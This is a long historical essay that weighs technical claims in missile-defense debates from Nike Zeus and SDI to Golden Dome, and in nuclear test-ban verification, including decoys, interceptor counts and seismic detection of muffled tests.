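Jastrow answered arguments of this kind with a calculation by physicists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They had found that the number of satellites needed grows only with the square root of the number of missiles, so four times as many missiles would require only twice as many satellites. If the satellites are spread evenly, doubling their number brings each missile closer to a laser and roughly halves the time per kill, so twice as many lasers, each working twice as fast, destroy four times as many missiles. Jastrow was right to object to Carter's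 grouping of satellites in clusters of five, which loses this advantage. But the rule holds only while the missiles are spread out too. If the new missiles are all in one field, most of the added satellites are too far away to help, and the number of satellites needed rises almost in proportion to the number of missiles.

The UCS panel made a larger mistake about the neutral particle beam, a stream of fast hydrogen atoms that could wreck a missile's electronics. The panel calculated that the accelerator would weigh 40,000 tons, too heavy to put into orbit. It had assumed that a wider beam needed a wider accelerator, but the beam can spread after it leaves a small one. Jastrow put the correct weight at 25 tons, which would make the panel's estimate 1,600 times too high. According to Jastrow, Carter was also wrong to suggest that a tenth of an inch of lead would protect a missile from the beam.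 A table in Carter's own paper implied about an inch and a half, which would be more than a missile could carry.

Jastrow noticed that all these errors made the defense look harder to build. He blamed motivated reasoning, though not by that name, and did not accuse anyone of lying. He was right about the direction of the numerical mistakes he documented, and the UCS authors admitted two of them.

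Jastrow's broader charge, that every error and omission ran against the defense, is wrong. The UCS panel's first estimates assumed perfect mirrors, instant aiming and a Soviet Union that did nothing in response, all of which favored the defense. Jastrow also looked for mistakes on only one side, and his own reasoning favored the defense. He first checked the satellite count by turning a sheet of celluloid over a map of the Arctic. This method can show how many satellites are needed to keep the missile fields in view, but not how many are needed to destroy 1,400 missiles in 150 seconds. He later mocked Garwin for pricing a fast-burning missile at $10 million per warhead when an Air Force general put an ordinary small missile at $60 million. But the general's figure was for a missile "deployed", while Carter had reported $10 million to $15 million as the price of the missile alone.

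One of Jastrow's complaints was about the standard of success. Carter had calculated that defending 1,000 military sites in the last moments of an attack would take 280,000 interceptors, because the Soviet Union might aim its entire attack at any one of them. Jastrow asked why anyone would fire thousands of warheads at a single silo, and cited professionals who thought 5,000 interceptors would be enough. Carter's premise follows if every site must survive any possible attack, but Jastrow's objection is fair if it is enough for most silos to survive a plausible one.

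The satellite count also mattered less to the critics' case than Jastrow supposed, because they argued that laser satellites would be easy to destroy. For a time they could quote even Edward Teller, who preferred the X-ray laser and had said that orbiting lasers "must be deployed in great numbers at terrible cost" and could be destroyed before an attack. Jastrow said that Teller had changed his mind by late 1985.

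### The physicists' study of 1987

The American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists in the United States, published its own study of directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams) in April 1987. Seventeen members worked on it for 18 months. Their instructions, printed in Physics Today, were to estimate how components would perform against representative targets, without evaluating any particular system in detail. This was a narrower question than whether SDI would work.

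The panel found "significant gaps" in the science and engineering. It judged that chemical lasers fell short of the performance they needed by a factor of at least 100, and that an excimer laser (a type that emits ultraviolet light) would need a billion watts of power. It estimated that it would take "a decade or more" of research to decide whether such weapons would be effective and survive an attack. Members of the panel drew policy conclusions from this. Gwynne reported in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that the findings cast doubt on recent moves toward early deployment, and that SDI's supporters asked whether the panelists had interpreted their subject too broadly.

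Holmes (1987), in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed*, made that objection for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supported SDI. He called the physics basically good as far as it went, but objected that the panel had left out kinetic (hit-to-kill) weapons, which the Pentagon hoped to deploy first. He also thought the panel had gone beyond physics in calling the survival of a space-based defense "highly questionable". He was right about kinetic weapons, so the study could not be used to judge the first phase. He disagreed with the panel about timing less than his title suggests, since he wrote that scientists in the program had long expected some of these weapons to take at least ten years.

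A month later, *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (Holmes, 1987) reported objections to the study's numbers from Lowell Wood of Livermore and Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos. They said that chemical lasers fell short by a factor of about 10, not 100, and that the excimer laser needed six million watts. Like Jastrow, they charged that the errors always made the defense look harder. Both men worked at laboratories involved in SDI research, but they also knew the equipment better than most of their opponents.

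Wood and Canavan's dispute with the panel over missiles that burn out quickly depended on how high those missiles had to be to release their warheads. A neutral particle beam cannot reach far into the atmosphere, so a missile whose engines stop early is safe from it while they burn. Wood and Canavan answered that the missile still could not release its warheads until it reached about 145 km, well within the beam's reach. Carter had reported from Defense Department studies that the release could be complete by 110 km, about where Wood and Canavan put the lower limit of the beam. Nobody had built such a missile, so neither height came from a test.

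Frederick Seitz, a former president of the Physical Society, went further than Wood and Canavan, saying he had known no precedent in 55 years for the society issuing so flawed a document. His best argument was that the society's governing council had publicly condemned early deployment even though its panel had not studied kinetic weapons. He called this declaration political as well as scientific, and he was right. Seitz also had a stake in the debate, since he and Jastrow had helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which argued for missile defense. His objections to the council did not show that lasers were any closer to being usable, and even by Wood and Canavan's smaller estimate of the gap, the weapon did not yet exist.

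### Software for a war that happens once

David Parnas, a software engineer who had long worked on Navy aircraft programs, joined SDI's advisory panel on computing in 1985. He resigned within weeks and explained his reasons in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He had no general objection to military work, and his position went against his financial interest because resigning meant giving up a fee of $1,000 a day.

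Parnas argued that engineers can trust a bridge after a few tests because small changes in load have small effects, so a bridge that holds 10 tons and 20 tons will also hold 15. In software, one wrong character can change everything a program does, and a large program has too many possible states for anyone to test more than a tiny fraction. People trust large programs because they have used them for years and repaired them when they failed. A missile defense would get its first realistic use in a nuclear attack, against warheads and decoys whose behavior its programmers could only guess. The attack would last half an hour, which is too short to repair the program. Parnas concluded that even if the program happened to be correct, the country would never have good reason to believe so, and would therefore never give up the threat of retaliation that Reagan wanted to replace.

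John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence research, answered such arguments in July 1985. He objected that nobody yet knew what sensors or weapons the program would control, so estimates of ten million instructions were guesses, and he called it a mistake to suppose that only a nuclear war could test the software (McCarthy 1985). In a letter a few days later, he accused the scientists of speaking "beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI (McCarthy 1985). Whether or not the charge was fair to the physicists, it does not fit Parnas, who was a leading authority on software design.

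The panel that Parnas had left, later known as the Eastport Study Group, gave a better reply that December. It agreed that software was a central difficulty and criticized the contractors for planning one tightly coordinated system. It proposed many battle stations that could each work alone, so engineers could test them separately and one failure would not spread. This weakens Parnas's argument but doesn't refute it, because stations built to the same design can share the same mistake, and an opponent can surprise all of them at once.

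A failure of the kind Parnas feared occurred in the 1991 Gulf War. A Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours, and a timing error in its tracking program had grown to a third of a second. The battery did not detect an incoming Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans. As Parnas would have expected, earlier testing had missed the fault and it appeared in use. But the Army could correct it afterwards, because a regional defense fights many small engagements and its builders can learn from them. Parnas's argument is therefore much weaker against a partial defense than against a shield that must work the first time.

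### Where the claims stand in 2026

The United States has deployed neither the total shield nor the 1987 first phase. It did install ground-based interceptors to defend against small attacks. These destroy warheads by colliding with them, a method the Army first demonstrated in June 1984, when an interceptor struck a dummy warhead more than 100 miles up. Two shorter-range systems that the SDI Organization helped to start, the newer Patriot interceptor and the Army's THAAD, use the same method and have been used in combat. The country has no lasers or interceptors in orbit to defend it, although Golden Dome may change that.

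High-energy lasers have reached the battlefield on a much smaller scale. At the end of 2025, Israel took delivery of Iron Beam, a ground-based laser of about 100 kilowatts for use against rockets, mortar shells and drones at ranges of up to about 10 km. The American destroyer *Preble* carries a laser of about 60 kilowatts and shot down a drone with it in a 2024 test. Carter's baseline weapon had 200 times the power of Iron Beam and had to reach targets thousands of kilometers away. The Airborne Laser, which the Pentagon abandoned, came closer in power, at about a megawatt. The lasers now in service run on electricity and amplify light in solid materials such as glass fiber. Carter did not list them among the designs of 1984, but he predicted that a new family of concepts might attract attention within a few years.

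The table scores the main technical claims by what had happened by December 2026.

| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| UCS, 1984: a total defense is unattainable | Right so far, though the expected Soviet countermeasures never faced a real system |
| Carter, 1984: a near-perfect defense is too remote a prospect to guide policy | Right so far |
| UCS, 1984: 2,400 lasers and a 40,000-ton accelerator | Wrong, and withdrawn |
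| Jastrow, 1984: about 90 lasers would be enough | Never tested |
| Jastrow, 1984: the neutral particle beam is a most promising weapon | Wrong so far, since nobody has deployed one |
| American Physical Society, 1987: a decade or more of research before a decision on beam weapons | Right |
| Holmes, 1987: a kinetic first phase could be deployed in the 1990s | Did not happen, with the Cold War over and the budget cut |
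| Parnas, 1985: nobody could ever trust the software of a full shield | Never tested |

The critics also judged the relative merits of the weapons better than Jastrow did. In 1984 the UCS panel ranked homing interceptors as the most fully developed option and particle beams as the least promising, and the United States eventually deployed homing interceptors. The panel doubted that anyone could build a satisfactory defense around them. Whether today's system refutes that doubt again depends on what the defense is supposed to do, because the panel was judging a defense against thousands of Soviet warheads.

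The critics' political forecasts were less accurate. Bethe and colleagues wrote in 1984 that pursuing Reagan's program would "inevitably" stimulate a large increase in Soviet offensive forces, and the UCS panel called the hope that missile defense might help bring negotiated cuts totally unrealistic. In 1987 and 1991, while the research was still under way, the superpowers signed treaties to reduce their missiles. The treaties do not show what deploying a shield would have done, but the critics had predicted that pursuing one would be enough to cause a Soviet buildup.

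SDI's former directors, James Abrahamson and Henry Cooper, made those treaties a main part of their defense of the program. In a 1993 paper, since reprinted in the *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, they credited SDI with bringing the Soviet Union back to arms talks and hastening the end of the Cold War. They also pointed to sensors, computers and electronics that had become smaller and cheaper, in many cases by a factor of ten or more. They argued that the government would have spent about $30 billion on much the same technologies without SDI, so it was fair to judge the program by the difference it had made. That is a reasonable way to judge a research program, but it is a different standard from the one Reagan announced. On missile defense itself, they wrote that with the necessary funding the country could begin to field effective defenses before the end of the 1990s; the first interceptors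 were installed in Alaska in 2004.

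## Guessing the opponent's response: missile decoys and hidden nuclear tests

The critics of Reagan's shield miscounted its satellites, but their main objection, that the Soviet Union would find a cheap way around whatever the United States built, did not depend on the count. Opponents of missile defense had made this argument since the early 1960s. Over the same decades, supporters of nuclear testing, mostly their political adversaries, made a similar argument against test-ban treaties. Seismometers might detect announced explosions, they said, but a government that meant to cheat would know how to hide one.

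Critics in both cases accept that the device works on the test range but argue that a clever opponent would defeat it, which is hard to refute. The opponent takes no part in the tests, so a success doesn't answer the objection. If the builder tests against a countermeasure of its own, the critic can reply that the enemy would choose a better one. Years without an attack or a detected nuclear test don't help much either. A missile shield that nobody has attacked has never faced an enemy's decoys, and monitors would find no secret nuclear tests whether there were none or the cheat hid them well. Only a war or an exposed cheat would settle the matter, and both policies exist to prevent those things. In the meantime, people can check how well a countermeasure works when someone tries it and whether the opponent could afford it.

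### The Army's assurances

A test in July 1962 gave some support to the 1961 assurance by Richard Morse, the Army's research director, that Nike Zeus could be operable within a decade. A Zeus fired from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific passed within about 2 km of a dummy warhead that an Atlas missile had carried from California. That was close enough, because an armed Zeus would have carried a nuclear charge of several hundred kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT).

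The Kennedy administration still refused to deploy Zeus. The system had to intercept warheads at high altitude, before air resistance had separated them from lighter decoys, and its radars could follow only a few objects at a time. A Soviet missile that released a handful of decoys would have overwhelmed it. The Army in effect acknowledged this weakness by redesigning the system as Nike-X, which had electronically steered radars that could track many objects and a second interceptor, Sprint, fast enough to wait until the atmosphere had slowed the decoys.

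In 1966 the Army assured Congress that Nike-X was sound, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that President Lyndon Johnson build it. Herbert York, the Pentagon's first director of research and engineering, later described a White House meeting in January 1967 at which Johnson asked the current and former presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors whether it would work against a Soviet attack. All of them said no. They had served three presidents from both parties, and several had run weapons programs, so political alignment is a poor explanation of their verdict.

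That September, Johnson's government announced the thinner Sentinel system, to defend against China instead. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted the critics' argument about the Soviet Union, which he said would respond by adding warheads, but he argued that China would have few missiles and little experience. He expected China to have a modest force of ICBMs by the mid-1970s. It did not test one over its full range until 1980, so the threat used to justify Sentinel came later than he expected, which also delayed any chance to see whether Chinese decoys would have beaten the system.

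### Why decoys work in space

Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin answered McNamara in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Garwin, a physicist at IBM, had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and both men had advised the government on missile defense. They argued that even China could afford the tricks needed to get through Sentinel. The physics has not changed since, and the American Physical Society panel reviewed it again in 2025.

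A light decoy and a warhead follow the same path in space, so the defender has to tell them apart by how they look rather than by how they slow down.

The strength of an object's radar echo depends on its shape and surface and hardly at all on its weight, so a balloon of metal-coated plastic can return the same echo as a warhead. An infrared sensor measures heat, and a thin balloon changes temperature faster than a solid warhead, but the attacker can disguise this with a suitable coating or a small heater. The attacker can also distribute a decoy's weight so that it spins and wobbles as a warhead would.

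Hiding the warhead is easier than making decoys that look like it. The attacker can put the warhead inside a balloon and release it among empty balloons that all differ a little from one another. The defender then has no description of the warhead to look for. According to the panel, an attacker might need flight tests, which other countries could observe, to be sure that lookalike decoys work, but could use ground facilities to test balloons that hide the warhead.

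The interceptor has little time to tell the warhead from the decoys. Its own infrared sensor first detects the objects about a minute before impact, as points of light, and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

Bethe and Garwin also worried about blackout. A nuclear explosion in space strips electrons from the thin air around it, and the resulting cloud weakens and bends radar beams. According to the panel, a one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would create a cloud more than 400 km across. In 1963 Pentagon researchers studied much smaller and thinner clouds and found that they caused an average position error of 4 km in radars operating at the frequency now used for tracking. Today's interceptors have to hit an object about a meter long.

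The decoy problem is in one respect harder now than it was in 1968. Spartan, Sentinel's long-range interceptor, carried a nuclear warhead of several megatons, whose X-rays could have destroyed light decoys over a wide area. Today's hit-to-kill interceptors destroy only the object they hit.

President Richard Nixon's Safeguard avoided much of this difficulty by defending missile silos. A concrete silo can survive an explosion that would flatten a city, so Sprint could wait for the air to strip away the balloons and intercept in the last seconds. This was a good answer to Bethe and Garwin. The critics then argued that the Soviet Union could attack the large radar that each site's interceptors depended on, which was much easier to destroy than a silo, or send more warheads than the site had interceptors. The ABM Treaty later limited Grand Forks to 100 interceptors. Supporters and critics accused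 each other of bad arithmetic, and a professional society held an inquiry into the testimony in 1971. By the time Grand Forks opened, the Soviet Union was putting several warheads on each of its large missiles, so it could have used up the site's interceptors. I think the critics were right about Safeguard, though no attack ever tested the system.

### What interceptors have hit

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense, the system in Alaska and California, has destroyed its target in 11 of 20 intercept tests since 1999. If each interceptor had a 55 percent chance of success and failures were independent, four fired at the same warhead would have a 96 percent chance of at least one hit. But independence is a strong assumption. Firing more interceptors does not help if they share a design flaw or are all chasing the same decoy balloon.

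The panel expects the military to fire four or five interceptors at every object it cannot rule out. At about $70 million per interceptor, it would cost roughly $300 million to destroy what may be a balloon, and the 44 interceptors would run out after about ten objects. Lockheed Martin is developing a replacement that carries several kill vehicles, the parts that collide with targets. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the replacement passed two tests in 2026 after an 18-month delay over its rocket motor. It will give the defender more shots, but these will not help distinguish warheads from decoys.

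The testers have not tried the system against the kind of decoy that Bethe and Garwin described. The decoys they did use were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and they programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. In every successful test the sun lit the target against a dark background. Only two tests used targets with the range of an ICBM, and no test involved several missiles at once. The Pentagon's director of testing says the system has demonstrated that it can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The Physical Society panel accepts that the full planned system may have some capability against such threats. It also concluded that the system has not yet proved reliable, even in carefully scripted tests, and would probably do poorly in battle. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the first version of the panel's study, as Breaking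 Defense reported in *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

Other hit-to-kill weapons have done better. In November 2020 a Navy ship near Hawaii destroyed an ICBM-range target with an SM-3 interceptor, which the Navy had developed against shorter-range missiles. Conditions were favorable, but the ship still had to move to a better position first. The Army's THAAD made its first combat intercept in January 2022, against a missile fired at the United Arab Emirates from Yemen. Israel's Arrow 3 made its first in November 2023, and the SM-3 in April 2024.

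That April Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. About half failed on their own. Of the roughly 60 others, about ten hit their targets and perhaps ten more fell too far away to count, so the panel estimated that American and Israeli defenses stopped 60 to 80 percent. During the war of June 2025 the reported figure was about 85 percent. Scientific American's *What’s the Plan for ‘Golden Dome’?* credited that to Iron Dome, but Israel uses Iron Dome mainly against short-range rockets and relies on Arrow and other systems for ballistic missiles. The physicist David Wright told the magazine that interceptors can now "hit a bullet with a bullet, under good circumstances". Because Wright is a longtime critic of missile defense, his statement should carry more weight than the same claim from a manufacturer.

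Missile defenses have also failed in combat. In 2017 Saudi forces fired five Patriot interceptors at a missile from Yemen, but its warhead still exploded at Riyadh's airport. Inkstick's *Is Trump’s Golden Dome Missile Defense System a Pipe Dream?*, a critical article, says that American and Israeli systems "repeatedly failed" during the recent war with Iran. If Iran fired hundreds of missiles, the systems could have failed repeatedly and still had a high success rate, so the claim is weak evidence without a count of attempts.

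Combat has thus shown that one missile can regularly hit another, but it has done much less to weaken the argument about decoys. Patriot, Iron Dome and two of Israel's other systems work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys fall behind the warhead. Arrow 3 and the SM-3 work above it, but there is no public evidence that either has had to distinguish a warhead from decoys made to match it. An ICBM's warhead also travels at more than 7 km per second, over twice the speed of the missiles in these battles.

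The decoy problem may have a partial solution. In 2012 a committee of the US National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, called telling warheads from other objects the most formidable challenge for a midcourse defense and found that the current system lacked basic features needed for this. The committee proposed a new design in which high-resolution radars would watch the objects for a long time, the interceptor would keep receiving their data in flight, and the defender would fire, look at the result and fire again. The Pentagon chose smaller improvements to the existing system. The claim that no current design can tell warheads from good decoys is therefore well supported, but the committee's design might be able to, and nobody has built it.

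### The dispute over Golden Dome

The space-based part of Golden Dome is supposed to hit a missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release decoys. Critics have focused on its cost and on how an opponent would respond.

Frederick Lamb of the University of Illinois chaired the Physical Society panel, and Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists co-chaired it. *Golden Dome* (Lamb and Grego, July 2025) called a comprehensive shield "almost certainly technically infeasible". *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, October 2026) omits "almost certainly" from its title and states that there is no prospect, for the foreseeable future, of a defense against a major Russian or Chinese missile attack. The two articles and the panel's study are largely the work of the same people, so they are not three independent opinions.

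Few supporters dispute what Lamb and Grego say about a major attack. A witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in April that the program would defend against "accidental, unauthorized, rogue, decapitation, and coercive attacks", a list that leaves out an all-out strike. Lamb and Grego therefore focus mostly on smaller attacks, and they take the sizes from an Atlantic Council report that supports defending the homeland. A North Korean attack might soon involve 20 missiles, each with several warheads. A rogue Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, and a single accidental launch could involve five to ten warheads. Even these smaller attacks are larger than anything the current system has faced in a test.

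How many orbiting interceptors the country would need depends mainly on which attack the estimator has in mind, as the estimates below show.

| Estimate by | Affiliation | Attack considered | Interceptors in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society panel | Universities, weapons laboratories and arms-control groups | One North Korean liquid-fuel missile | At least 400 |
| The same panel | The same | Ten such missiles | About 4,000 |
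| Todd Harrison | American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank | One missile from anywhere on Earth, with two interceptors in reach on average | About 1,900 |
| CBO | Congress | Ten missiles launched almost together | 7,800 |
| Lair and colleagues | Foreign Policy Research Institute | Four North Korean missiles that burn for only 100 seconds | 5,646 |
| Lair and colleagues | The same | 110 Chinese missiles from one silo field | 27,319 |
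| Booz Allen Hamilton | Defense contractor | Not specified | 2,000 |

Harrison's figure comes from *How Golden Dome's space-based missile interceptors would work* (Scoles 2026), and the contractor's comes from *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein 2026). Sam Lair, Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein work at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank, and the New-Land Foundation paid for their study. They oppose the interceptors, but they used a formula that two advocates, Edward Teller and Gregory Canavan, published in 1990.

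In that formula, the number of interceptors needed is inversely proportional to the square of the time available to reach the missile. An interceptor that flies at 4 km per second and takes 30 seconds to release has 70 seconds to catch a missile that burns for 100 seconds, so it can cover 280 km. Against North Korea's Hwasong-15, which burns for about 289 seconds, it would have 259 seconds and could cover more than 1,000 km. With everything else equal, the formula gives about 400 interceptors for four missiles like the Hwasong-15 and more than 5,600 for four that burn for 100 seconds. An attacker who shortens the burn this much can therefore force the defender to buy about 14 times as many satellites.

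The 100-second missile is the weak point of this estimate. Lair and colleagues call it notional and do not say that North Korea can build one. They chose it to show how much burn time matters, but it also makes the defender's task look much harder than it is today. Their assumptions about cost and performance, however, favor the defender. They assumed $1.3 million per interceptor, although a kill vehicle for the current ground-based system costs about $60 million in today's money. They also assumed that every interceptor would reach full speed at once and never miss. Under these assumptions, the shield against four fast missiles costs $24 billion to put up and almost $5 billion a year to maintain, because the satellites fall out of orbit after about five years.

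The CBO's figure is much higher, about $720 billion over 20 years for the space layer, because it assumed $22 million per satellite, according to SpacePolicyOnline. Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat who calls the program a giveaway to contractors, requested the estimate, according to his office's *Trump’s “Golden Dome” Could Cost Taxpayers More Than $1.2 Trillion*. But he did not choose the assumptions. The CBO is nonpartisan, and *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) explains that the agency had to invent a design because the Pentagon had published none.

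David Mosher, who runs the CBO's national security division, agrees with General Guetlein that the estimate is not for the system the Pentagon is building. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026), he told an audience at Brookings that his office had priced the shield Trump ordered in 2025, and that a Pentagon briefing would probably not change its analysis. The estimate is therefore only weak evidence about the system Guetlein intends to build.

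Guetlein also says that the CBO based its estimate on old technology, while he is counting on artificial intelligence, advanced computing and directed-energy weapons. Mosher concedes that new technology might bring down costs, especially in space, but says in *Golden Dome Secrecy Poses Challenge for Estimating Costs* (Air & Space Forces Magazine), "We tend to estimate what we see." His method will miss a real breakthrough, but outsiders can't examine the breakthroughs Guetlein is relying on. *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate* (Defense One, 2026) reports that when the CBO published its figure, the program's defenders declined to explain where it was wrong.

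His statements have become more modest. In May he promised an operational system to defend the whole country by 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *CBO's $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate based on bad data* (2026). By September the first stage covered only attacks on leaders and attacks by rogue states. He has also told Congress that if intercepting missiles from space during the boost phase is "not affordable and scalable, we will not produce it", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Costly Illusion of Golden Dome*. The man in charge of the program has therefore not yet committed to building its most expensive part.

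Other supporters object less to Lamb and Grego's arithmetic than to their standard, which is whether a nuclear warhead gets through. Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank whose donors include defense companies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no air defense can protect an entire country all the time. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* states no such limit when it presents Golden Dome as a way to protect the American people from enemy missiles. A defense that lets some missiles through may still be worth something if the aim is to make a small attack less likely to succeed.

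Some supporters have also proposed a cheaper use of the satellites, which is to intercept warheads in midcourse. Sherman (2025) reported that Michael Griffin, a former Pentagon technology chief, regards this as the easier job for weapons in orbit. The satellites would have many minutes to reach their targets, so the country would need fewer of them. But by midcourse the missile has released its decoys, and Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026) pointed out that this gives up the reason for putting interceptors in space. The system would also have the same weakness that Bethe and Garwin found in Sentinel.

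Tests have begun, but they have not yet addressed how an opponent might respond. After two exercises in the summer of 2026, Guetlein said the system would be effective against threats "as they are currently designed", according to Aerospace America. His critics expect those designs to change. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson told DefenseScoop that the tests were meant to check software and the links between sensors and weapons (*Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Twelve companies have passed ground tests of components for orbiting interceptors, and flight tests will start in 2027. The Arms Control Association describes the next milestone as reaching a chosen point in space, with $126 million for each team that does so.

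An informative test would need someone other than the builder to choose the decoys. The JASON group, independent scientists who advise the Pentagon, recommended a similar arrangement in 2010, in which outside laboratories would have full access to the program and devise countermeasures to defeat it. Such a test couldn't prove what North Korea or Russia would do, but success against a skilled team playing the enemy would answer much of the critics' case, and failure would spare the government years of spending.

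### Hidden nuclear tests

In the dispute over test bans, the hawks were the ones who argued that a clever opponent would get around the technology. In the summer of 1958, scientists from four countries on each side of the Cold War met in Geneva as the Conference of Experts. They concluded that 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships could detect underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, roughly a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and identify most of them.

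Telling explosions from earthquakes was the hard part, because thousands of earthquakes of similar size happen every year. An explosion pushes the ground outward in all directions, so every station first records a push. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations first record a push and others a pull. When the event is small, background noise hides this first movement. American tests in Nevada in October 1958 showed that the first movement was harder to read than the conference had assumed, and American scientists raised their estimate of the smallest explosion the network could identify from 5 kilotons to about 20.

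Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out how a cheat might hide a test much better. Edward Teller, who opposed a test ban, encouraged the work. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and melts the rock around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb goes off in the middle of a large cavern, the hot gas spreads out before it presses on the walls, so they flex without breaking and the wave is far weaker. Latter's group calculated that a cavern could weaken the signal by a factor of 300.

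Bethe supported a ban, but he checked the theory of muffling and accepted it. In late 1959 he had what he called "the doubtful honor of presenting the theory of the big hole" to the Soviet delegation in Geneva, and he wrote the next year that doing so had embarrassed him. This is one of the clearest cases in this history of an expert accepting a result that hurt his own side. Muffling was sound physics, whatever Teller's motives for promoting it.

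But the predicted reduction in the signal was too high. In 1964 the United States exploded a 5.3-kiloton bomb in a salt dome in Mississippi, which left a cavity about 17 meters in radius. Two years later it exploded a 0.38-kiloton bomb inside that cavity. The signal was about 70 times weaker than a bomb of the same size would have produced if packed tightly into the ground. In 1976 the Soviet Union tried something similar with an 8-to-10-kiloton bomb in an old cavity in Kazakhstan. The cavity was too small to muffle the explosion completely, and instruments in Scandinavia recorded it.

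In hard rock, the seismic magnitude of an explosion is roughly 4.45 plus 0.75 times the logarithm of its yield in kilotons, so a one-kiloton bomb registers about 4.45. Muffling the signal by the Mississippi factor of 70 subtracts 1.85, which leaves 2.6, the size of a minor tremor or a large mining blast. To muffle the bomb fully, though, a country would need a cavity about 50 meters across, deep underground in suitable rock, and would have to dispose of the excavated rock without satellites noticing. A 5-kiloton bomb would need a cavity about 85 meters across. If the walls crack, radioactive gas may leak out and reveal the test.

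Estimates of what the instruments can catch have fallen over the decades.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Ordinary underground test | Muffled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Conference of Experts | 5 kilotons, with a network that nobody built | Not considered |
| 1960 | United States government | About 20 kilotons, with the same network | Up to 300 times larger, in theory |
| 1988 | Congress's Office of Technology Assessment | Well below the figures for muffled tests | 10 kilotons from outside the Soviet Union, 1 to 2 with stations inside it |
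| 1996 | Design goal of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty's network | 1 kiloton | No goal |
| 2002 | National Academies committee | 0.1 kilotons in Europe, Asia, North America and North Africa | 1 to 2 kilotons |
| 2012 | National Academies committee | Well below 1 kiloton worldwide | Tests of several kilotons probably detectable |
| 2026 | Head of the treaty's organization | About 0.5 kilotons | No figure |

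The improvement came from better instruments, stations closer to the test sites, and the discovery that explosions and earthquakes produce different proportions of certain waves at short range. North Korea's first test, in 2006, provided a check. It had a yield of less than a kiloton, yet more than 20 stations of the unfinished treaty network recorded it, and a station in Canada later picked up radioactive xenon from it. North Korea had announced the test and did not try to muffle it, so the detection confirmed the figures only for ordinary tests.

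When the Senate debated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, opponents could truthfully say that nobody could verify it completely, because it bans nuclear explosions of any size. Supporters replied that tests too small to detect would have little military use. The Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. In 2002 a National Academies committee agreed with the supporters, concluding that a country could not confidently hide an underground test larger than one or two kilotons. The 2012 committee thought that Russia or China would need several larger tests to develop a really new strategic weapon. Opponents worried about smaller gains, such as better low-yield weapons, and a detection threshold doesn't show whether tests below it could produce them.

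Accusations of actual cheating have a poor record so far. In the 1980s the Reagan administration charged that the Soviet Union had probably broken the 150-kiloton test limit the two countries had agreed on in 1974. Some of the evidence rested on a calibration error. The rock under Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's energy than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so Soviet tests looked two to three times too large when measured on the Nevada scale. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment found the Soviet tests consistent with the limit, and that year each country measured an explosion at the other's site. In August 1997 American officials suspected a secret Russian test in the Arctic, but the event was an earthquake under the Kara Sea, well away from the test site.

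The most recent case is harder to judge. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and muffling the explosion to hide it. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban treaty's organization, confirmed that one of its stations had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart, but said the data could not show what caused them. China denied the charge.

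The recording cannot settle this. By the formula above, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 5 tons of TNT without muffling and about 1.6 kilotons with the full Mississippi factor. DiNanno spoke of Chinese preparations for tests of hundreds of tons, which falls within that range. The signal fits his accusation, but it also fits a minor tremor or an ordinary blast. American officials may have other intelligence that they have not released. The treaty would allow inspectors to visit the site if it were in force, but it is not, partly because the United States and China never ratified it.

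### Keeping warheads without testing them

Supporters of testing also claimed that the United States could not keep its own warheads reliable under a ban. This claim has been easier to check because it doesn't depend on how an opponent responds.

In 1978 the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, urged President Jimmy Carter not to accept a complete ban on nuclear tests, partly for this reason. In 1987 Livermore scientists reported to Congress that about a third of modern warhead types had needed nuclear tests after entering service to resolve problems. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, reviewed the cases and disagreed. He found that most of the problems were in warheads that the laboratories had not tested properly before they entered service, many of them from a pause in testing between 1958 and 1961. In his view, a thoroughly tested warhead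 could be kept in service by inspecting it and rebuilding it to the same design.

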